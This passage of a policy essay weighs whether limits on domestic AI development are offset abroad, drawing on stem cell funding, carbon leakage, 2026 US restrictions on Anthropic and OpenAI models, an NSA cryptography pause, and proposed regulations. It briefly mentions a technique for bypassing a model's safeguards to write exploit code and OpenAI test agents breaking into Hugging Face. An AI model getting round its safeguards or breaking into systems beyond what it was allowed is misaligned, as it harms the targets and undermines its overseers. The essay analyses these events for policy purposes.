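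Furman and colleagues estimated that American work was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans with foreign collaborators drove the recovery. So within a few years researchers had found ways around the limit, which applied to only one source of funding.

The figure can't show that over a third of the research moved abroad, though people often read it that way. In the example above, the Americans fell 35% short even though they published more than before. The shortfall would grow if foreign laboratories took over work that Americans had dropped, because the foreign total would rise, but it would also grow if nobody did that work. Two other papers give partial evidence of movement. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES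 cell research*, found that the American share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. Aaron Levine (2006), in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists*, found that US stem cell scientists were more likely than others to get job offers from abroad.

Those offers suggest the kind of movement abroad that Nora Belrose predicted for AI researchers during a pause. But a stem cell laboratory needs far less equipment than a frontier AI developer, and a scientist who moved to Britain or Singapore could soon be working again. An AI researcher who moved to China would face a shortage of chips. A closer parallel would be a government that stopped funding AI research but let companies continue, which hardly anyone proposes. Stem cell research also involved no adversary to defend against, so the case is evidence only about whether work moves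 abroad.

### Carbon leakage

Economists have a measure for the problem of restraint offset abroad. When one country taxes or caps carbon emissions, some polluting production may move to countries without such rules. Carbon leakage is the share of the domestic cut that increases elsewhere cancel out:

leakage = increase in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If a policy cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 14 tonnes as a result, leakage is 14% and global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes. At 100% leakage, the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 100% it raises them. The objection to domestic AI limits is in effect that leakage of risk would exceed 100%.

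Leakage has two main causes. A steelmaker facing a carbon price may lose customers to foreign competitors or build its next plant abroad. And when a large economy burns less coal and oil, the world price falls, so other countries burn more.

Most estimates come from simulations of the world economy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 such studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014). Leakage was typically 5% to 25%, and averaged 14%. When the simulated countries also charged importers for the carbon emitted in making the goods they imported, the average fell to 6%.

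Studies of what companies did have found even less leakage. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers inside the European Union's carbon market with similar firms outside it. The market led the regulated firms to cut emissions by 14% to 16%, and the study found no evidence that they outsourced production to unregulated firms or countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that companies shifted emissions to their own foreign plants between 2007 and 2014. But the carbon price was low for much of that time, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave, so a much harsher limit might cause more leakage. These studies also can't detect leakage through world fuel prices.

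Both causes of leakage have counterparts in AI. Investment could move to foreign developers, and a domestic halt would release chips and engineers that they could try to obtain. Diffusion works in the opposite direction, because a halt would leave foreign developers with less to copy. If this effect reduced foreign progress by four points on some capability scale while the halt reduced domestic progress by ten, leakage would be minus 40%. Climate economists also recognise that leakage can be negative, since clean technology developed under one country's rules can spread and reduce emissions elsewhere.

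Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, so a small leak does a small amount of harm. But a single foreign AI model could cause a catastrophe even if total foreign development had hardly increased. Low carbon leakage is therefore a reason to doubt that whole industries move when one country acts alone, but it is little help in judging the danger from the most determined foreign developer.

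### Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

The American government's first restriction on a commercial AI model took effect without notice. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. It did not ban American customers, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

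| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues its order; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | Government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

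Outsiders have had to piece together the reasons for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not published it. A US official confirmed to the press that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a broader fear in the administration that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

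Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the technique. The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order only kept from foreigners what they could already get from a Chinese model.

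Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but security experts who opposed the order made the same point about Kimi. The government may also have been worried about more than that one technique. Fable 5 had all the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a general way past them eventually.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often, so some of the disruption to legitimate users continued after the controls ended.

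Cyber defenders lost access and objected publicly. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed within days. They argued that the order took the best tools from the people who most needed them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

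The letter's two main claims are in tension. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the letter said other models, including Chinese ones, could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders could have used those models for the same work. They lost something they couldn't replace only where Mythos 5 was better than every other available model, and nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfound or unrepaired as a result. The loss was probably small, because the suspension lasted 19 days, or two weeks for the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back first, and the programme for repairing open-source software already had far more findings than people could check.

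New US export controls gave foreign developers a selling point. Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser describe the response in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

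Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order, because training a model takes more than a few days. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. A restriction that began in mid-June can't explain much of that growth. It would take later figures to tell whether customers left American models because of the order.

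The suspension should also have hindered distillation. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order and did not return until 1 July, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3. This timing supports Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 came too late to help Moonshot much. No one has measured whether the suspension slowed any Chinese developer, and 19 days is too short for the usual tests to detect a difference.

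The order also affected Anthropic's own research, because it barred foreign employees from the company's best model. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Some will have become citizens, but such an order could still slow domestic development considerably if it lasted.

The restriction on OpenAI was gentler. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices cited security in asking the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this voluntary, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite "optimal". The limited preview lasted 13 days, until the broad launch described in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

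Trusted partners got GPT-5.6 before the public did, so any defenders among them had a short head start. The order against Anthropic gave nobody a head start and took Mythos 5 away from people already using it for defence. Both measures limited access to finished models but did not forbid companies to train new ones. They are therefore good evidence about how to design a limit on release, but almost no evidence about what a halt to training would do.

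### Cryptography research in December 2026

The second AI case is closer to a limit on research itself. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, as Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, as the journalist Maura Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

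The companies confirmed the discoveries behind the request but did not confirm the request itself. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods and, according to the companies, do not put the public in immediate danger. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They are keeping their methods and the dates of the discoveries secret.

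OpenAI may have restricted its own research first. Faisal cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against a slowdown. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose but to keep making discoveries. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. And Goldwasser says nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". Slowing legitimate research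 would not prevent adversaries from finding the same things. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

The joint statement cites this argument and adds that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports the argument, since a discovery that two groups make within months of each other is probably within reach of a third. But both companies are American, and their unreleased models are ahead of anything public. Goldwasser's argument shows that a pause can't keep a discovery from others forever, but not how long a pause could delay them.

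The length of that delay matters because replacing the world's encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. That could still take nearly seven months from the date of their statement. Foreign models were about four to seven months behind on most of the year's cybersecurity tests. If the same lag held for cryptography, which nobody outside has measured, a foreign developer could find the weaknesses while many slower organisations were still exposed.

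Goldwasser's argument leaves out another benefit of delay. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied. Those stay safe only if nobody learns to break the old encryption until the secrets no longer matter. Domestic research may help someone break it sooner, particularly if China steals the results, as VandeHei says some intelligence officials fear.

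But without the research, the government might not have issued its warning so soon. The NSA urged faster upgrades on 2 December, after the companies had disclosed their findings, and eight large technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The first discovery therefore helped defenders by showing them that they needed to act. Developing it into a practical attack would help them much less and would give a thief far more to steal. A pause on only that later work would be easier to justify than a pause on all searches for weaknesses.

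### When others make up the difference

In all of these cases, foreigners mostly carried on as before. There is little sign that one country's restraint made its rivals speed up, apart from some recruitment of stem cell scientists and perhaps some extra sales for open-weight models. This only partly answers the objection to domestic limits, because a rival that keeps its current pace can still overtake a country that slows down.

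How much foreign work replaces restricted domestic work depends heavily on cost. Most European factories did not move, because moving heavy industry is expensive. Stem cell researchers needed only another source of money. Frontier AI looks more like heavy industry because it needs chips and power, and foreign developers also save money by learning from American models. Both facts suggest that foreign developers would only partly make up for a domestic halt, at least in the first few months.

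A rival that wants a technology badly enough may develop it despite the cost. The Soviet Union funded an enormous biological weapons programme because its leaders wanted the weapons and thought the Americans were making them too. The Chinese company Z.ai wants customers, and might abandon a line of research that stopped being profitable. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war would be much harder to discourage, and its progress would be harder to judge. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights reveal roughly how capable those models are, but a military programme would publish nothing, and the Soviet case suggests that other countries could misjudge its size for years.

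A country that holds back has little control over cost, motive and secrecy, but it can decide whether to exempt defensive work. Nixon allowed vaccine research to continue, and the White House let approved partners use GPT-5.6 early, but the order of 12 June made no exception even for Anthropic's defensive partners. Replacement standards for cryptography already exist, so most organisations can protect their future messages without a stronger AI model, and a pause in looking for new attacks would not stop them from adopting those standards.

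## Which government measures reduce the danger from foreign models, and which increase it?

Governments use the word "restriction" for measures with opposite effects. Requiring a company to protect its models from theft keeps foreign developers further behind, but stopping its research helps them catch up. The value of a measure depends on whether it makes domestic AI less dangerous, whether it shortens the domestic lead, whether it takes tools away from defenders, and whether it affects foreign models at all, and few measures do well on all four.

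### Duties to test, report and be audited

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

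Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated the cost of such rules. It put dangerous-capability tests at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added another 1% for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, so a 2% rise in training costs would cut its advantage to 9.8 times.

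Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years of progress. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% rise amounts to a delay of three to six days.

He accepts that heavier rules could cost much more. Ten rules that each added 10% of the original cost would double the price of training and halve the advantage from tenfold to fivefold. By the same conversion, that halving equals a loss of roughly four to seven months, about as long as the whole lead in most 2026 estimates.

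The conversion from computing power to lead time now looks doubtful. A tenfold US advantage in computing power should have put China one to two years behind, but testers in 2026 found lags of three to eight months. Computing power evidently isn't all that separates the two countries, so the days a rule adds before the next training run may matter more than the money it costs. A company can test a finished model while its researchers start on the next one, but they would have to wait if a regulator had to approve each training run first.

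Proposed rules have become stricter. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser compare his plan to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. They also dispute the claim that China would gain because it doesn't regulate, pointing out that Chinese companies had filed more than 700 generative AI models with the authorities by the end of 2025. China's reviews do little about weapons or hacking, but they show that an industry can move fast even when its models are reviewed before release.

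Alexander worries more about laws that burden the users of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and employers that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks China's best chance is to put slightly weaker models to work in factories, schools and drones, so a law that deters small organisations from using AI could harm the United States more than tests at five or six large companies would.

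Testing requirements can't bind a foreign developer that does no business in the state. They can still help protect against its models, because finding a dangerous capability in an American model gives warning of what open-weight models may be able to do a few months later.

### A slower pace

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

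- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors.
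- Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Attention to internal use is important because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a rule on releases would not have covered them.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

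During a waiting period, researchers keep using the older model, so the time they lose depends on how much faster the new one would have made them. If it would have made them 20% faster, a 90-day wait loses them 15 days, because they spend 90 days on work that would have taken 75. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose 45 days. For a 14-day wait, the losses are about two days and seven days. This loss recurs with each new model, and it grows from a small delay to a larger one as AI takes over the research. The Straits Times reports that METR has found Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

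In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait assume that companies apply it to every small improvement, starting in January 2027.

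A delay of up to five months could use up most of a lead of three to eight months. Foreign developers would have less to copy during the delay, so the lead would shrink by less than the full length of the delay. But the delay would be longest late in development, and in Gan's model, rules that slowed the leader late backfired. The 14-day version uses up little of the lead but also adds little safety, so its main value may be as practice.

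Anthropic also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, chiefly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. The two men are measuring different things, since a company can lose six weeks of sales without AI as a whole slowing down much.

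One company's restraint also leaves its domestic competitors free to continue. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A federal law would bind Google too, but not the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The argument depends heavily on those other ways, because Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. On 6 December he wrote that the United States should not pause AI development unless China does too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only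 pause AI development if China does* (2026).

Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, longer than the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

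### A halt

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

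If companies obeyed, pausing American AI development until a new agency issued rules would reduce the danger from new domestic models more than any other proposal here. But the pause would have no fixed end. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the agency took a year to open and another year and a half to issue its main mortgage rules. If an AI agency took as long, American development would stop for two and a half years, and on Gan's assumptions a Chinese developer would catch up in one.

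The bill could also weaken defence. It would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design biological or chemical weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. As a precaution, Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, as able to help with known weapons of that kind. Read strictly, the ban might therefore remove models that companies now use to repair their software. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking. It is hard to remove a model's ability to hack without also removing its ability to find software flaws.

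The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. According to Roll Call, he argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't address the concern about China.

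Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the trade-offs in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down only as far as it can without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. The Sanders-Casar pause could start as burning a lead and turn into dropping out without anyone deciding to drop out.

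Carlsmith first considers a slowdown that everyone observes. During the delay, people would keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might have prevented, and civilisation would stay exposed to other disasters. He puts the yearly risk of death at about 0.75% per person and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and he thinks the first few years would easily achieve that. If only one country slows down, the delay must also make up for the extra danger from whoever overtakes it, so the required cut in risk could be much larger.

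One such danger is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, perhaps permanently. Carlsmith supports restraint, but thinks people in AI safety have often been unwilling to admit that this trade-off exists. He is still fairly hopeful about domestic regulation. A regulator doesn't have to build AI to decide whether a company may proceed, just as aviation authorities certify planes they don't make. He prefers conditions for each new stage of development to a single pause, partly because a government could adjust them if unapproved projects were catching up. The Sanders-Casar summary doesn't provide for such adjustments.

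Carlsmith also worries that delayed progress might arrive in a burst, a problem known as an overhang. Chips and training methods can keep improving during a halt, and developers can use all the improvements at once when it ends. He cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year halt on large training runs, the same chips would afterwards do the work of eight times as many, and developers would have new chips too. Society would then face two years of postponed changes within a few months. A government that foresaw this jump might also be afraid to end the halt.

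*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post responding to the worry that a halt in AI development would be followed by a burst of rapid progress, looked for such bursts in other technologies and concluded that there were none. This is somewhat reassuring, but few governments have halted a technology while its main ingredients kept getting cheaper, so there are few comparable cases. Methods would probably also improve more slowly during a halt, since researchers need computing power to test them. A rule limiting how fast companies could scale up afterwards would reduce the danger further.

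A burst of rapid AI development after a halt would have one advantage for a country worried about foreign models, because domestic developers who had fallen behind could recover their lead. But they would be moving fastest at the point when the halt was supposed to have made them careful.

### Limits on release, and security for the weights

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models to selected partners first and slowed the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, Constantin reports. The federal government's scheme is milder and voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a 30-day cybersecurity review before a model's release, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

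A month's review before release barely reduces the research lead, because the company's own staff can keep using the model. It also stops outsiders from distilling the newest outputs during that month. Defenders benefit if they get early access, as Project Glasswing's partners did, but are worse off if a government order leads a company to switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A law that delays release should therefore specify which defenders get early access and what happens to that access in an emergency.

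Limits on release don't protect against an AI system that escapes from the company testing it. They might also push foreign customers towards Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. But both projects chose Qwen in 2025, before the US government had restricted any AI model, so Qwen's price and openness must have been attractive enough without such limits.

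Protecting model weights from theft is the easiest measure to recommend. Better security makes it harder for foreign spies to steal from a developer and for an AI system to escape, and it takes nothing away from defenders. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, called this the strictest AI security rule on the books in 2025, and thought such rules might leave the United States further ahead of China than it would be with no safety laws.

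Requiring developers to report on their security is still weaker than requiring them to make their systems secure. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, according to Parekh. Anthropic's own models did much of the searching. The company put a lot of effort into this, but its systems also had thousands of flaws beforehand. Governments could set minimum security standards and send people to test whether developers meet them. Stricter security slows research somewhat, because fewer employees can work with the best models, and it can't stop foreign developers from learning from published papers or from model answers they buy.

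### Rules on foreign models

A government can regulate a foreign model directly if its developer wants customers in the country. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the riskiest models must assess the risks, test the models against attack, and report incidents.

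A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million and could also lose its European customers, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A small foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe has no European sales to lose. If it also has no staff or bank accounts there, the Commission would struggle to collect even the €15 million.

Governments enforce market rules through something within their reach, such as an office, a paying customer or an app store, but a downloaded model needs none of these. Suppose someone in a third country downloads Kimi K3, removes its refusals and uses it against a hospital in Rotterdam. Moonshot, the model's developer, has sold nothing in Europe, and the attacker has broken no condition of sale. Dutch police can investigate the attack, but nobody could have used the AI Act to prevent it.

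Banning a foreign app does not stop people from using the model behind it if the weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. These measures served their purpose of keeping personal information off Chinese servers, but the weights of DeepSeek's R1 remained available throughout. In February the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors, a harmless example of how freely anyone can alter such a model.

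Banning downloads of foreign models would probably increase the danger. Hospitals and software companies would obey the ban and lose a free tool for checking their own systems, while criminals would get the files from somewhere else.

The EU, like some other places, depends on foreign frontier models, including the leading American ones. Europe has no lead over the United States or China to protect, so halting its own frontier development would do little to its position in the race, but would also remove little of the danger. The EU's influence comes from its customers. If the Commission makes an American company test a model more thoroughly before selling it in Europe, people elsewhere may benefit too, since companies usually sell much the same model everywhere.

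The Commission's strongest power, blocking a model, is also the riskiest for Europe to use. If it blocked an American model, European defenders would lose access while attackers could still use Chinese models. A temporary block could be justified if it lasted only until the company fixed a specific fault. In the longer term, Europe, like Canada, would do better to negotiate guaranteed access for its defenders, and to pay for repairs and for backups that keep working if Washington cuts off foreign users again.

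### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are the main measure that can slow a foreign developer before it trains a model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed one of the larger gaps in these controls. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, so they didn't have to import them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

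Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). When a developer releases a major model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, and with a year between releases the average is six months. If the report is right, Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier would therefore grow by three months, even if each new model came as close to the frontier on its release day as before. However, unnamed sources have their own motives, and Moonshot may find other chips.

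Chip controls also affect how long a domestic slowdown can last. On the estimate that Carlsmith uses, where better methods halve the required computing power every eight months, a rival with a share f of a halted leader's computing power catches up in

8 × log₂(1/f) months

By this formula, a rival with half the computing power would be only eight months behind, one with a tenth about 27 months, and one with a hundredth 53 months. Chinese developers are already much closer to the frontier than the formula implies, presumably because they learn from American models, so the real gaps would be shorter. Even so, selling a rival more chips should still reduce how long the seller could later pause before the rival caught up.

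In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed the chip sales then under discussion. By his figures, testing rules would reduce a tenfold American advantage only to 9.8. Alexander finds it odd that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including David Sacks, have opposed strict chip controls. The agency that enforces the controls had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts told him was too little.

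Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls have failed. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tighter restrictions, and they think the restrictions may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient AI. They also point out that chip controls can't affect China's lead in areas such as rare earths, batteries and robots.

The narrowing gap is weak evidence for their claim. Chinese developers were distilling American models and using smuggled or rented Nvidia chips during the same years, and nobody knows how close they would have come with unrestricted supplies. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it in order to direct demand to domestic manufacturers, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could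 get. This counts against their claim, because China was evidently willing to use worse chips for the sake of self-sufficiency even when it could have had better American ones. Alexander similarly argues that Beijing has long wanted to depend on no outside power for important technology.

Export controls probably give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more urgency, and they will work less well once those chipmakers catch up. But Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be roughly a hundredfold behind Nvidia in 2028. A measure that works for only several years is a poor way to keep AI from China permanently, but a reasonable way to gain time for safety work or for repairing software. That time is useful only if people do the work, and the controls can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

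Amodei wants to combine chip controls with limits on the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz supports including the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in the annual defence law. Chips that report their location would help enforce chip controls now by exposing smugglers, and could help inspectors check a future agreement to slow down.

### The measures compared

The entries for the lead and for foreign models are judgements, and they depend on how much foreign developers learn from domestic ones.

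| Measure | Danger from domestic AI | Domestic lead | Defence | Effect on foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to test, report and be audited | Somewhat lower | Shorter by days | Helped by earlier warning | None directly |
| Wait of 14 days before new models help build successors | Slightly lower | Shorter by weeks at most | Little change | Slight delay, with less to copy |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Lower | Shorter by up to five months | Little change if security work is exempt | Some delay, with less to copy |
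| Halt with no fixed end | Much lower at first | Shrinks each month and could disappear | Weakened if the halt is long | Slower progress until they catch up |
| Delayed release with early access for defenders | Less misuse, but no less risk of escape | Same or slightly longer | Stronger | Less to distil |
| Sudden withdrawal of a model from everyone | Less misuse | About the same | Weaker | Less to distil, but more customers |
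| Security for model weights | Lower | Longer | No loss | Harder to build by theft |
| Power to block models from the market | Lower if companies test more | No direct effect | Weaker if a useful model is blocked | Binds sellers, but not downloaded copies |
| Bans on foreign apps | None | None | Little change | Protects users' data only |
| Bans on downloading foreign models | None | None | Weaker | Attackers ignore them |
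| Chip controls | None directly | Longer, for some years | No direct loss | Slows training, but can't recall published models |

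## Would other countries follow a country that held back?

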